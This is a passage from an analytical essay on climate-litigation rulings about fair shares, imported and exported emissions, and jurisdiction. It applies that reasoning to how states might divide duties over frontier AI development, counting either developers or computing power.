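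In November 2023, in a case brought by the Belgian association Klimaatzaak, the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered the federal government and the Flemish and Brussels regions to cut Belgian emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. The European Union had adopted the same percentage for its members together. In effect, Belgium had to cut at least as much as the Union as a whole, much as the Netherlands had to match the minimum for developed countries.

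Germany's Constitutional Court came closer to using a formula in *Neubauer*, its 2021 decision on the German climate law. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a government-appointed panel of scientists, had calculated a national carbon budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 by dividing a global budget according to population. The judges accepted the figure as a guide, although they said the constitution contains no exact formula for distributing the effort. They observed that Germany's planned cut of 55% by 2030 would use up most of the 6.7 gigatonnes.

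The judges left the 2030 target in place but found the law unconstitutional because it included too little detail on how emissions would fall after 2030. That left younger people to face drastic cuts and the loss of freedom that would come with them. The budget helped expose that problem even though its exact size was uncertain. It was also fairly generous, since the Council had aimed for 1.75°C. A 1.5°C limit with the same 67% chance of staying within it would have roughly halved the budget.

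In July 2023, Spain's Supreme Court dismissed a claim by Greenpeace and other organisations, which had asked it to raise the government's planned emissions cut for 2030 from 23% below 1990 levels to at least 55%. The judges found that the plan was consistent with Spain's commitments within the European Union, and that a court should not substitute its own target for the government's. Four months later, the Brussels court imposed the same percentage on Belgium that the Spanish plaintiffs had sought. The outcomes differed because the two courts disagreed about how far judges may go in correcting a government's choice.

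### What the International Court of Justice added

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another and future generations on climate change. The opinion isn't binding, but national courts take such opinions seriously. Its main contribution on fair shares was to settle that, under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, burdens should reflect states' "historical and current contributions" to emissions as well as their present capabilities and national circumstances.

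Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, considers this a significant advance. The 1992 climate convention mentions developed countries' past emissions only in its preamble and does not connect them to responsibility. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement don't mention them. Some governments had fought for decades to keep it that way. According to IPCC figures the judges quoted, developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4%. After the opinion, it is difficult to argue that a fair share can ignore this history altogether. Rajamani was external counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, so she is not neutral, but she is quite critical of the result.

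Her main complaint is that the judges did not follow through when they discussed the duty to prevent serious environmental harm, which binds states whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. They relied on differences in capability and did not explain what role past emissions should play. They also left open whether common but differentiated responsibilities is a binding principle in its own right, and used it only to interpret other rules, not to create new obligations. That weakens any attempt to rule out an allocation key using the principle alone.

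The opinion does say that states must cooperate to achieve concrete reduction targets, or a method for determining what each state should contribute. Rajamani calls this "surprisingly prescriptive yet delightfully vague". States tried concrete targets in the Kyoto Protocol and then moved away from them. Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge, and the review every five years may assess only the progress of all states together. No institution is responsible for comparing states' shares.

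The judges also described a spectrum of states from developed to least developed, with a group in between that has grown richer since 1992 and can now do more. Judge Xue Hanqin counted 40 developed states, 44 least developed ones and 110 in between, and objected that the opinion gave no criteria for the middle group. Rajamani agrees, but points out that the treaties have no criteria for their categories either. The countries on the original list of developed countries had put themselves on it.

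She expects the opinion to have more effect outside the treaty system, where critics can challenge a government that ignores its historical emissions. In December 2025, the French association Notre Affaire à Tous announced a new case over France's fair share, and a Dutch court used the opinion a month later.

### The ruling on Bonaire

Greenpeace sued the Dutch state on behalf of the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that belongs to the Netherlands. It argued that the Netherlands was emitting more than its fair share and doing too little to protect the island from rising seas and heat. It asked the court to order net zero emissions by 2030. Its alternatives included a Dutch carbon budget of 448 million tonnes from January 2024, according to a note on the case by the law firm Houthoff, *Rechtbank verplicht Staat tot scherpere emissiedoelen en klimaatadaptatieplan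 voor Bonaire*. That is almost the same as the Swiss figure from 2020, although the Netherlands has twice as many people as Switzerland, partly because the world used up so much of its budget in the four years between.

On 28 January 2026, The Hague District Court (2026) found that Dutch climate policy violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. Like the Supreme Court in *Urgenda*, the judges began with a collective figure for emission cuts. Governments had agreed at climate conferences that the world needed to cut emissions by 43% from 2019 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The judges treated these figures as the minimum for every developed country, because developed countries are supposed to take the lead.

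Beyond the minimum, the judges left the government considerable freedom. They agreed with Greenpeace that a country like the Netherlands owes more than an average state, but held that it may make the extra effort in other ways, such as helping poorer countries cut their emissions or adapt. Failing to cut its own emissions faster than the agreed percentage was therefore not a violation in itself. This freedom matters particularly for the capacity key, because a negative budget makes sense if a state can meet part of its share with money, even though it looks absurd as a limit on domestic emissions.

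In *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt doubt that the 43% figure can support a legal obligation on the Netherlands. In the conference decision, governments only "recognize" that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a global cut of that size. The decision is not legally binding, and the judges did not explain how it created an obligation for the Netherlands.

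Applying the 43% figure to every country is also a problem because it is a form of grandfathering, in which each keeps its existing share of total emissions. Rajamani and colleagues reject constant emission ratios for this reason. The judges softened the problem by calling 43% a minimum, but that minimum still allows more emissions per head to a country that started with more.

The Hague District Court was stricter about grandfathering when it assessed the government's own reasoning. The state acknowledged that the method was controversial, and it did not adequately contest that its policy assumed emissions per person well above the global average budget per person. In September 2023, the Dutch Ministry of Finance had warned that the country would exceed its remaining carbon budget within two years. The court held that a state that relies significantly on a controversial method has to explain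 why the result is equitable. It counted the missing explanation against the Netherlands but did not declare grandfathering illegal.

This seems the most promising answer so far to the objection that choosing a key is politics. The government chooses the key, and the judges ask it for reasons that fit the principles it has signed up to, without having to decide whether 0.44 gigatonnes or minus 5.3 is correct. But a government with competent lawyers can produce reasons for almost any key, and at some point a judge will have to say that a government's reasons aren't good enough.

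The remedy follows the same approach. The judges gave the state 18 months, until late July 2027, to put binding economy-wide targets into law, with intermediate steps up to 2050. It must also disclose the remaining emission allowance its policy relies on, though not necessarily as a carbon budget. The judges refused to set the targets themselves. De Jong and van Asselt point out that this postpones the hardest question, which is whether the targets are a fair share. If Greenpeace challenges the new targets as too weak, the court supervising compliance may have to answer that question with little guidance from the original ruling. It could not impose a percentage target of its own, because the judges dismissed that part of Greenpeace's claim.

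The government announced in April 2026 that it would appeal. Ministers considered the ruling "substantively flawed", according to a newspaper report cited in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling* (2026). The state also asked for permission to ignore the order in the meantime. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal in The Hague refused on 24 November, except for aviation and shipping, on which Greenpeace had never asked for an order. Greenpeace regards the European Union's 55% target as enforceable in court, but at the hearing the state's lawyer denied that it binds the Netherlands individually in that way. The appeal and the work on the new targets continue.

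## What the Court did with Switzerland's imported emissions

The Swiss figures so far use *production-based accounting*, which assigns emissions to the country where they occur. *Consumption-based accounting* assigns them to the country whose residents and government buy the finished goods. Switzerland's emissions are modest by the first method but high by the second, and the KlimaSeniorinnen wanted the Court to consider both. The Court agreed to hear the complaint about imports but decided the case without relying on it.

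### Counting by territory and by consumption

To get from territorial emissions to consumption emissions, a statistician makes two adjustments:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

If a Swiss factory makes a machine for a German buyer, the emissions move from the Swiss account to the German one. If a Swiss household buys a Chinese washing machine, the emissions of the Chinese factory and its suppliers go onto the Swiss account. Emissions released abroad in making goods that a country imports and consumes are its *embedded emissions*. One country's exports are another's imports, so the adjustments cancel out worldwide and both methods divide the same total.

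The European Court of Human Rights took its main figure from Switzerland's Federal Office for the Environment, which estimated that imports made up about 70% of the country's greenhouse gas footprint in 2015. Leaving exports aside, halving Switzerland's domestic emissions would cut that footprint by only about 15%, while halving the emissions behind its imports would cut it by about 35%. Even if Switzerland eliminated its domestic emissions, about 70% of the footprint would remain.

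The accounting method also affects how long a carbon budget lasts. Switzerland's equal per-person budget would last 12 years if only territorial emissions counted, but less than four if imports also counted and made up 70% of the footprint. This calculation is rough because it ignores exports and applies a figure for all greenhouse gases to carbon dioxide alone, but it suggests that the accounting method can matter about as much as the allocation key.

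Territorial accounting can also reward a country for moving its emissions elsewhere. Suppose a Swiss cement works that emits 10 units closes, and builders import the same cement from a dirtier plant that emits 12. Home emissions fall by a third, from 30 to 20, but the footprint rises from 100 to 102. This is *leakage*, in which a regulated activity moves to a state with weaker rules.

The case for territorial accounting is mostly about control. A government can inspect, tax or close a factory on its own soil, but it can influence a foreign factory only through what its own residents buy. Consumption-based accounting deals better with leakage and is arguably fairer, since the Swiss use the washing machines they import. Using both methods in a system of shares can count the same emissions twice. If Switzerland counts the emissions from making a washing machine it imported from China, and China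 counts them too, the same tonne uses up part of two national budgets.

### How a late complaint got in

The KlimaSeniorinnen applied to the Court in November 2020 but first explicitly raised embedded emissions in October 2021, in additional written observations. The Grand Chamber asked both sides whether the issue was part of the case, and it dealt with their answers in paragraphs 275 to 283 of the judgment.

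The Swiss government said the case did not cover imported emissions. In the Swiss courts, the applicants had asked only for cuts on Swiss territory. Much of their argument in Strasbourg also relied on the Paris Agreement, which in the government's view concerned national contributions and domestic measures. The government asked the Court to treat imports as outside the case, or else to reject the complaint about them because the applicants had raised it too late and had never put it to a Swiss court. The applicants replied that they had only spelled out their original complaint, which was that Switzerland was not cutting emissions in line with the 1.5°C limit.

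The Court accepted this. It may not decide a case on facts that the complaint doesn't cover, but the original complaint was "rather general", and an annex to the application had said that Switzerland should do "everything in its power to do its share". The judges took this to cover the country's overall contribution to climate change. They also noted that the Swiss environment department had rejected the applicants' first request on the ground that it aimed to reduce carbon dioxide emissions worldwide and not only in their immediate surroundings. That made it hard for the government to argue that the request concerned only Swiss territory. The Swiss courts had never examined the merits, so their view on imports could not be known.

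In paragraph 280 the Court went further and said it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to discuss Switzerland's responsibility without taking imports into account. It relied on the Federal Office for the Environment but slightly overstated what the office had written. The office had said that emissions at home and abroad "must be recorded", which the Court paraphrased as saying that embedded emissions must be taken into account in the overall assessment of Swiss emissions. An office can record emissions without implying that the state is legally responsible for them.

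### Why it mattered that the applicants lived in Switzerland

The government's other objection was about jurisdiction. Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, states owe the Convention rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". The government accepted that this covered the applicants' complaint about emissions in Switzerland, but denied that it covered their complaint about emissions in other countries. It argued that Swiss authorities had no direct control over the foreign sources, and that the climate treaties make each state responsible for emissions on its own territory.

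The Swiss government also cited *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022), about French women and children held in camps in north-eastern Syria. The Court had held in that case that France's ability to bring them home did not by itself place them within French jurisdiction with respect to their ill-treatment in the camps. The Swiss government argued that its ability to influence foreign emissions similarly could not create jurisdiction over those emissions.

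The applicants replied that they wanted Switzerland to take measures at home for the benefit of people there, not to act abroad or protect anyone abroad. In paragraph 287 the Court agreed that there was "no genuine issue of jurisdiction". All the applicants lived in Switzerland, so Switzerland had to answer for any violation of their rights legally attributable to it. Whether emissions behind Swiss imports could amount to such a violation was a question of responsibility, to be decided on the merits.

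This reasoning makes jurisdiction depend on where the victim lives, whether the emissions occur in Switzerland or abroad. All the judges, including Tim Eicke, who dissented on most other issues, voted to dismiss both objections.

### What paragraph 283 left undecided

In paragraph 283, the Court admitted the complaint about embedded emissions "without prejudice to the examination of the actual effects" of those emissions on Switzerland's responsibility under the Convention. This meant the Court would hear the argument but had not yet decided whether the argument was right.

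The Court never said how Switzerland's imported emissions affected its duties. It applied the law to Switzerland in paragraphs 555 to 574, none of which mentions imported goods. Paragraph 560 uses the phrase "external emissions", which the applicants had used for embedded emissions, but there it refers to cuts that Switzerland planned to achieve through measures abroad.

Even the carbon budget in paragraph 569 leaves out imported emissions. The applicant association based its estimate on the national greenhouse gas inventory, which counts emissions by territory. If the estimate had included imports, it would have shown Switzerland using up its equal share well before 2034. The Court had said in paragraph 280 that it was nearly impossible to discuss Switzerland's responsibility without considering imports, but it did so in paragraph 569.

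The judges most likely did not rule on imported emissions because Switzerland's domestic emissions were enough to find a violation. They left other disputes unresolved for the same reason, including whether Switzerland had done enough to adapt to heat. The Court therefore did not reject the complaint about imports, and another applicant could raise it again.

### Whether Switzerland must change its trade policy

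Geraldo Vidigal, who teaches law at the University of Amsterdam, reads much more into the judgment. In *International Trade and "Embedded Emissions" after KlimaSeniorinnen*, Vidigal argues that the ruling "all but requires" Switzerland to adopt a climate-oriented trade policy. The argument combines three parts of the judgment. In paragraph 280, the Court treats imports as essential to any discussion of Swiss responsibility. In paragraph 287, it rejects the defence that Switzerland has no jurisdiction over the matter. In paragraph 547, it requires each state to define a path to carbon neutrality suited to the sources and levels of its emissions. Vidigal concludes that if most of a country's footprint comes from imports, an adequate path has to deal with them.

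To reduce the emissions behind its imports, Switzerland could charge importers for the carbon released in making their goods, as the European Union plans to do from 2027 for six categories of products. It could also require certificates showing that goods with a potentially large carbon footprint came from cleaner production. More drastically, it could ban some imports. Vidigal points out that the European charge has the narrower purpose of stopping production from moving abroad to escape European carbon prices. On this reading of the judgment, Switzerland would have to reduce the emissions behind its imports even if the goods had never been made in Switzerland.

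Trade law would probably allow it. Vidigal explains that under current case law a state may restrict trade for a legitimate purpose if the measure really contributes to that purpose and applies even-handedly to domestic and foreign producers. A World Trade Organization panel has accepted that climate change affects the territory of every member. A charge on steel is easy to defend if the price per tonne of carbon is the same for Indian and Swiss steel, but a government could still discriminate by charging for products that are mostly imported and sparing equally dirty ones made at home.

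A Swiss import charge also conflicts with common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle the Court relied on for Switzerland's share. That principle might entitle poorer exporters to easier terms, and Vidigal leaves open whether a trade tribunal would permit them. Exporting countries might also object that the charge undermines their right under the Paris Agreement to set their own climate pledges. Vidigal expects particular resistance from former colonies with low historical emissions, which may see the charge as an attempt to stop them from growing rich the way Europe did.

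The narrower reading is a more convincing account of what the Court decided. Vidigal's article does not mention the reservation in paragraph 283. It also relies on the Court's description of imported emissions as "attributable" to Switzerland in paragraph 279, but that paragraph describes footprint statistics, which attribute an emission to whoever buys the goods. In paragraph 287, the Court uses the same word for violations that the law attributes to a state. The Court never said that emissions attributable in the statistical sense are also attributable in the legal one. Paragraph 547 gives the broader reading little support, since it refers to emissions and other factors "within its jurisdiction" and doesn't mention trade.

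The government's point about the treaties also has some force. The Court derived Switzerland's share from the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. If those treaties count emissions by territory, as the government said, it would be odd to measure the share by consumption. A court could answer that China and Switzerland may both have duties over the same emissions, even if carbon accounts should count them only once. China would have to clean up the factory and Switzerland would have to be careful what it buys, but because these duties overlap, they would not be shares of a fixed total.

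Under a weaker version of Vidigal's claim, which is easier to defend, Switzerland would have to count its imported emissions and explain how its policy deals with them, but would remain free to decide what to do. This fits the margin of appreciation, which gives governments wide discretion over the means of reducing emissions, such as an import charge or a ban, and less over the aims. Whether the national limit covers imports at all looks more like a question about aims. But the Court has not said so, and a government could reply that the required limit concerns only its own territory.

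### What has happened to the point since

Judge Eicke gave the broad reading some support in his separate opinion. He objected that the majority had imposed, with no basis in the Convention, a new duty on states to reduce climate change, "covering both" emissions on their territory and embedded emissions. His account carries some weight because he took part in the deliberations. But he does not cite a paragraph of the judgment that extends the duty to imports, and a dissenter has some reason to describe the majority's ruling as broadly as possible.

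Bähr, the applicants' lawyer, relies on the same sentence. She writes that Switzerland must take emissions from imports into account, citing only paragraph 280 and Eicke's opinion, but she leaves them out of her figures. Experts commissioned by the association and Greenpeace Switzerland calculated that even on the most generous key they used, Switzerland could emit no more than 260 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2023. Bähr compares this with the roughly 530 million tonnes of greenhouse gases that Switzerland would emit by 2050 under its own targets. Including imports would widen the gap considerably, but perhaps she didn't need them, since Swiss plans exceed the budget anyway.

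The official follow-up also seems to have concentrated on domestic emissions. In August 2024 the Swiss government said it already met the judgment's climate-policy requirements. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, a summary last checked in April 2026 by the intergovernmental democracy organisation, lists what the government has reported to the Committee of Ministers or relied on since. The list includes revised carbon dioxide legislation, a law on renewable electricity, and a target of cutting emissions by at least 65% from 1990 levels by 2035. Neither this list nor Bähr's account of the Committee's March 2025 decision mentions imports. Both accounts are second-hand, so someone may have raised imports in the filings, but the issue does not seem to have been prominent.

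### Why people in Portugal could not sue other states

The 17 Grand Chamber judges who ruled on Switzerland also rejected a claim by six young people from Portugal on the same day, in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). The applicants had brought their case after the forest fires of 2017, when a single outbreak killed more than 60 people less than an hour's drive from some of their homes. The European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether people in one country can hold the governments of others to account for climate change. The applicants had dropped their claim against Ukraine, leaving Portugal and 31 other states.

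They argued that a state contributes to climate change in four ways. It permits emissions on its territory, exports fossil fuels, imports goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, and lets its companies extract fossil fuels abroad or finance others that do. Production- and consumption-based accounting cover only the first and third.

The Court did not need to decide whether all four count, because it had no jurisdiction over the claims against the 31 other states. The applicants lived in Portugal, and none of the other governments controlled Portuguese territory or had authority over the applicants. A state does not acquire jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its decisions affect them. The applicants' citizenship of the European Union did not change this.

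The judges rejected the claims, but they accepted that states have ultimate control over the emissions on their territory, that these emissions have some causal connection with harm to people in other countries, and that climate change threatens humanity's existence. The applicants proposed that a state should have jurisdiction wherever it controls people's "Convention interests", meaning the things the rights protect, such as health and safety. The Court replied that this would let almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, sue any member state, and would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty".

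The applicants also feared that nobody would hold the other states responsible, since a case against Portugal alone could achieve little. The Court saw no risk of such a gap, because each state must answer for its own share of responsibility. In practice, each government answers in Strasbourg to people within its own jurisdiction. Germans can sue Germany, for example, and if enough people across Europe bring such cases against their own governments, the Portuguese benefit. This protects people less than the Court suggests, since someone in Portugal has to rely on strangers to bring the right cases. It also gives no protection against large emitters outside the Convention.

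The claim against Portugal failed instead because the applicants had gone to Strasbourg without first trying the Portuguese courts, although Portugal's constitution contains an enforceable right to a healthy environment. A later applicant who uses those courts first could bring much the same complaint against Portugal.

Armando Rocha writes on Verfassungsblog that it is dismaying at first glance for a human rights court not to hold states accountable for harm they cause abroad, but that earlier cases made the outcome predictable. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child define jurisdiction more broadly. The Court acknowledged this difference but declined to adopt their approach.

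Together, the two rulings produce an odd result. Suppose a German factory makes steel for a Swiss buyer. Germany can regulate the factory directly, while Switzerland cannot regulate it at all. Yet someone in Switzerland may bring a complaint in Strasbourg against Switzerland for importing the steel, but not against Germany for the factory's emissions. The rule gives people a claim against the government responsible for protecting them, which isn't always the government best able to stop the harm.

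### Norway's exported oil and gas

Norway's territorial emissions were 45 million tonnes in 2024, about a quarter of them from extracting oil and gas. That figure excludes what other countries emit when they burn the fuel Norway sells them. Consumption-based accounting also leaves those emissions out of Norway's total, because it assigns them to whoever buys the final goods. Holding Norway responsible for them would require counting emissions where the fuel was extracted.

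In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights dealt in detail for the first time with emissions released outside a state's territory. In 2016 Norway had granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, along with a Norwegian youth organisation and six of that organisation's current or former members, complained that the government had not properly assessed the effect on the climate, including emissions from burning the exported fuel. The government replied that the international climate framework does not make a state responsible for emissions from other states' territory.

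The Court examined only the procedure behind the licences. The applicants had also complained that Norway was not phasing out production from undiscovered deposits, but the Court held that this was outside the case because the Norwegian proceedings had concerned only the licensing decision. It rejected the individual applicants' complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it let the two organisations' complaints proceed.

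The Court's procedural requirements were quite demanding. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity of this kind, it must carry out an adequate and timely assessment in good faith, based on the best available science. For oil and gas production, the assessment must at least estimate the expected greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel "both within the country and abroad". The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their climate obligations, and consult the public while all options are still open.

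The Court found that Norway's assessment before the 2016 decision did not meet this standard. But it also found that the government could make up for this later, because a company with an exploration licence needs separate approval before it may extract anything. All seven judges found no violation of Article 8 (Heri and Jamali, 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*). The judgment became final on 28 January 2026, according to the European Court of Human Rights.

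The finding of no violation depends heavily on trust that Norway will assess the emissions from burning the fuel it extracts. The Court noted that Norway had apparently approved several extraction projects without doing so, and warned that waiving the assessment widely would defeat its purpose. It was reassured by a 2020 judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, a 2025 opinion of the EFTA Court (which interprets European market rules for Norway) and the government's promise to assess these emissions in future. The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign, which intervened in the case, said that the government had given explicit assurances like this before and had not kept them.

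The judgment requires Norway to count emissions that happen abroad, but not to reduce them. It sets no national budget for exported oil and gas, and no rule for dividing responsibility between Norway and the countries that burn the fuel. It still supports the weaker version of Vidigal's claim about Switzerland. To support the duty to estimate emissions at home and abroad, the Court told readers to compare paragraph 550 of the Swiss judgment, which contains the requirement to quantify national emissions. This shows that the Court does not think quantification must always stop at the border. But the comparison is only an analogy, and assessing one oil field is very different from setting a budget for a whole country.

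### Which claims remain possible

The three cases concern different applicants, states and kinds of emission, but they are consistent about who may complain against whom.

| Who complains | Against which state | About which emissions | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss residents, through an association | Switzerland | Those released abroad in making Swiss imports | The Court can hear the complaint, but has not decided whether Switzerland is responsible |
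| Residents of Portugal | Portugal | Any that Portugal causes or permits | Possible after using the Portuguese courts |
| Residents of Portugal | 31 other European states | Any that those states cause or permit | Inadmissible, because the applicants are not within those states' jurisdiction |
| Organisations acting for people in Norway | Norway | Those from burning exported oil and gas | Norway must estimate them before it approves extraction |

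A resident can therefore complain against the state where they live, even about emissions in another country, but a foreigner with no other connection to the producing state cannot complain against that state. The same would presumably apply to imported AI, so a Swiss patient harmed by a British model would have to bring a case against Switzerland in Strasbourg.

A Swiss resident who brought the import complaint again would still have to win on the merits. Under the real-prospect test, they would need to identify reasonable measures within Switzerland's power that could have reduced the harm. An import charge or rules on public purchasing might qualify, since the state controls its border and what it buys. The government's lack of control over foreign factories would then be a weaker defence than it sounds. It could better argue that the wide margin of appreciation allowed it to cut home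 emissions faster instead. The outcome might then depend on whether the judges thought the emissions limit Switzerland has to set must cover imports, or saw imports as only one of many places where it could make cuts.

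## Counting where AI is built: developers and computing power

Production-based accounting is harder to apply to AI than to a factory, because a company can develop a model in one country and train it in another. For example, its engineers might work in London while its machines run in Norway. A state's part in producing AI could therefore be measured by the developers based there or by the computing power on its territory. Both measures apply reasoning from climate policy to AI, and no court or treaty uses either to set a state's share of the duty.

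### What a home state can do

The developer measure bases each state's share on the frontier AI companies incorporated or managed there, or on the models those companies release. Its main advantage is that a home state has control over its companies. It can require a licence before a company trains a large model, inspect its offices, order it to stop, and prosecute directors who refuse. International law lets a state regulate its own companies even when they work abroad, so Britain could attach conditions to a British company's training run in Norway, although British inspectors would need Norwegian permission to enter the data centre.

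Home states have made little use of this power so far. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of seven countries and the European Union. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies on executive policy, agencies' existing powers, and state laws. Britain leaves AI to its sector regulators. Japan's 2025 law works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private firms. The European Union imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models, but these depend on the model being put on the European market, wherever the company is based. A government could hardly use its lack of a licensing law as a defence, since positive obligations include the duty to pass adequate laws.

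Expert opinion also favours looking at developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor for each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers and governance actors were rated most responsible, with a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, while companies that provide compute, cloud services or data scored comparatively low. According to the study, one safeguard built into a model can reduce several risks at once, and the firms and people who use the model would act too late or on too small a scale to deal with the most severe dangers.

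This suggests that Britain owes more than Norway, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the experts scored data-centre companies, not the governments of the countries where they operate. The study's definition of responsibility also combines an actor's part in causing the harm with its ability to prevent it, which climate law treats as separate grounds for a larger share. A developer might score 5 because it created the danger or because nobody else knows how to fix it.

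### How many developers each state has

There is no agreed list of frontier developers. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes AMI Labs in Paris in its table of major frontier laboratories as of March 2026, but lists no model from AMI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun launched AMI this year with €890 million. Most statistics avoid the need for such a list by counting models and assigning each to its developer's country.

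Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses data from the research institute Epoch AI on 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them (48%), American organisations 68 (41%), and organisations in the rest of the world 17. The data for 2026 include only 23 models up to July, too few to calculate shares.

Stanford University's AI Index puts the two countries in the opposite order, with 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese companies, according to The Next Web (2026). The two counts evidently use different criteria for including a model, and which country has the largest share depends on those criteria.

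Counting models also gives a minor release the same weight as the most capable system in the world. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, a gap that a count of releases doesn't measure. A company could also reduce its home state's share by releasing one large model instead of three smaller ones. Counting companies is similarly flawed, since two start-ups would outweigh one large company.

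Few governments matter, whichever count one uses. Akimitsu measures concentration with an index that economists use for markets. The index is the sum of the participants' squared shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. For developers, the index was about 490 in 2025, the same as for about 20 developers of equal size. For countries, the Chinese and American shares alone give about 4,000, the same as for two and a half countries of equal size.

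This concentration makes licensing feasible, because a handful of governments could cover most frontier AI development. But it also means that most states would have no share of the duty. Norway and Switzerland would owe nothing in the invented case, although both are rich and have competent regulators. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so counting people instead of companies would give Switzerland a sizeable share for its population.

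### Whether a home state answers for harm abroad

A home state that restrains a frontier developer mostly protects people in other countries. The developer measure therefore works best with a rule that makes states answer for harm abroad. The clearest such rule in human rights law comes from a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Colombia had requested the opinion because large infrastructure projects might harm the Caribbean Sea and the people who live around it.

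As *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* explains, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised two familiar grounds for jurisdiction abroad, control over territory and control over persons, and added a third, control over the activity that causes the harm. If an activity in one state damages the environment and thereby violates the rights of people in another, those people fall under the jurisdiction of the state where the activity took place, provided they show a causal link between the activity and the violation. The court reasoned that this state has effective control over the activity and is in a position to prevent the harm. In its summary of the opinion, the court stresses that jurisdiction abroad remains exceptional.

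Druzin and colleagues apply the opinion to AI, arguing that its principle "clearly" covers any threat to life that originates in a state's territory, including one from AI development. That goes beyond what the judges held, since the opinion concerns environmental damage. They also describe it as an opinion about climate change, which makes it seem closer to AI than it is. Colombia's question was about infrastructure, which can cause harm quite directly, as when a new port ruins a nearby fishery. Harm from an AI model may depend on a criminal in a third country misusing it. A claimant would have to prove that the model made a difference and that the state could have prevented its release.

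Even if the opinion extends to AI, it would cover both Norway and Britain without dividing the duty between them. It is also of little use against the states that matter most, because it interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States signed but never ratified, and China and the European states are outside the inter-American system. At the European Court of Human Rights, *Duarte Agostinho* rules out a comparable claim by a Swiss resident against Britain or Norway. The opinion would matter more for a data centre in Brazil or Chile, which accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction.

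General international law applies more widely, but it mainly gives claims to governments. Under the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That rule binds the United States and China as well as Norway. The word "knowingly" could make the rule hard to apply, because a host state may not know what a data centre's customers are training. Norway could not easily plead ignorance if it had never required operators to report large training runs, but Switzerland would still have to persuade a court that Norway should have required those reports.

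### How a developer can avoid its home state

The London company could respond to a strict British licence by moving to a country that doesn't require one. This kind of leakage is easier than in heavy industry because a company can change its legal seat without moving any machines. Counting the place of management as well as the place of incorporation makes leaving harder, because the directors would have to move too. But it can also give one company two home states, which might both count the same model or each leave it to the other.

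Subsidiaries cause the same difficulty even when no developer moves. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A rule that assigned every model to the parent company's state would give the United States the whole share for DeepMind's models, although British officials could inspect the laboratory. Assigning models to the subsidiary's state would let a parent choose its regulator by choosing where to put its research team. Both governments should probably have duties if the aim is to prevent harm, but calculating shares of a fixed total would require deciding how to split each model between them.

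A state should remain responsible for models its companies have already released, even if those companies later move abroad. One option, suggested by climate law's concern with historical emissions, is to assign each model permanently to the state where its developer was based when it released the model.

Public weights are a more serious problem. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run or alter the model without its developer. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked 2.04 billion downloads of models with public weights by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. After the weights are published, the developer's home state can still punish the company but can't recall the copies. Its power to prevent harm therefore depends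 almost entirely on what it requires before release.

People also build new models from the published ones. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. Suppose a programmer in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and publishes the result. On a strict reading, Brazil is now a home state, although the programmer did a tiny fraction of the work. Counting only whoever published the last version would leave out China, which had the better opportunity to prevent any resulting harm by requiring tests before the original release.

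### What the compute figures measure

The compute measure sets each state's share by the computing power on its territory. Because the data centres are within its borders, the host state can refuse them planning permission or a grid connection, inspect them, require operators to report who rents computing power and how much, and cut the electricity in an emergency. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion, and needed as much power as 250,000 American households.

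Pilz and colleagues compiled a data set of about 500 systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. Each system was on a single campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. As of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance in the data set and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, so a host government would mostly be regulating private firms.

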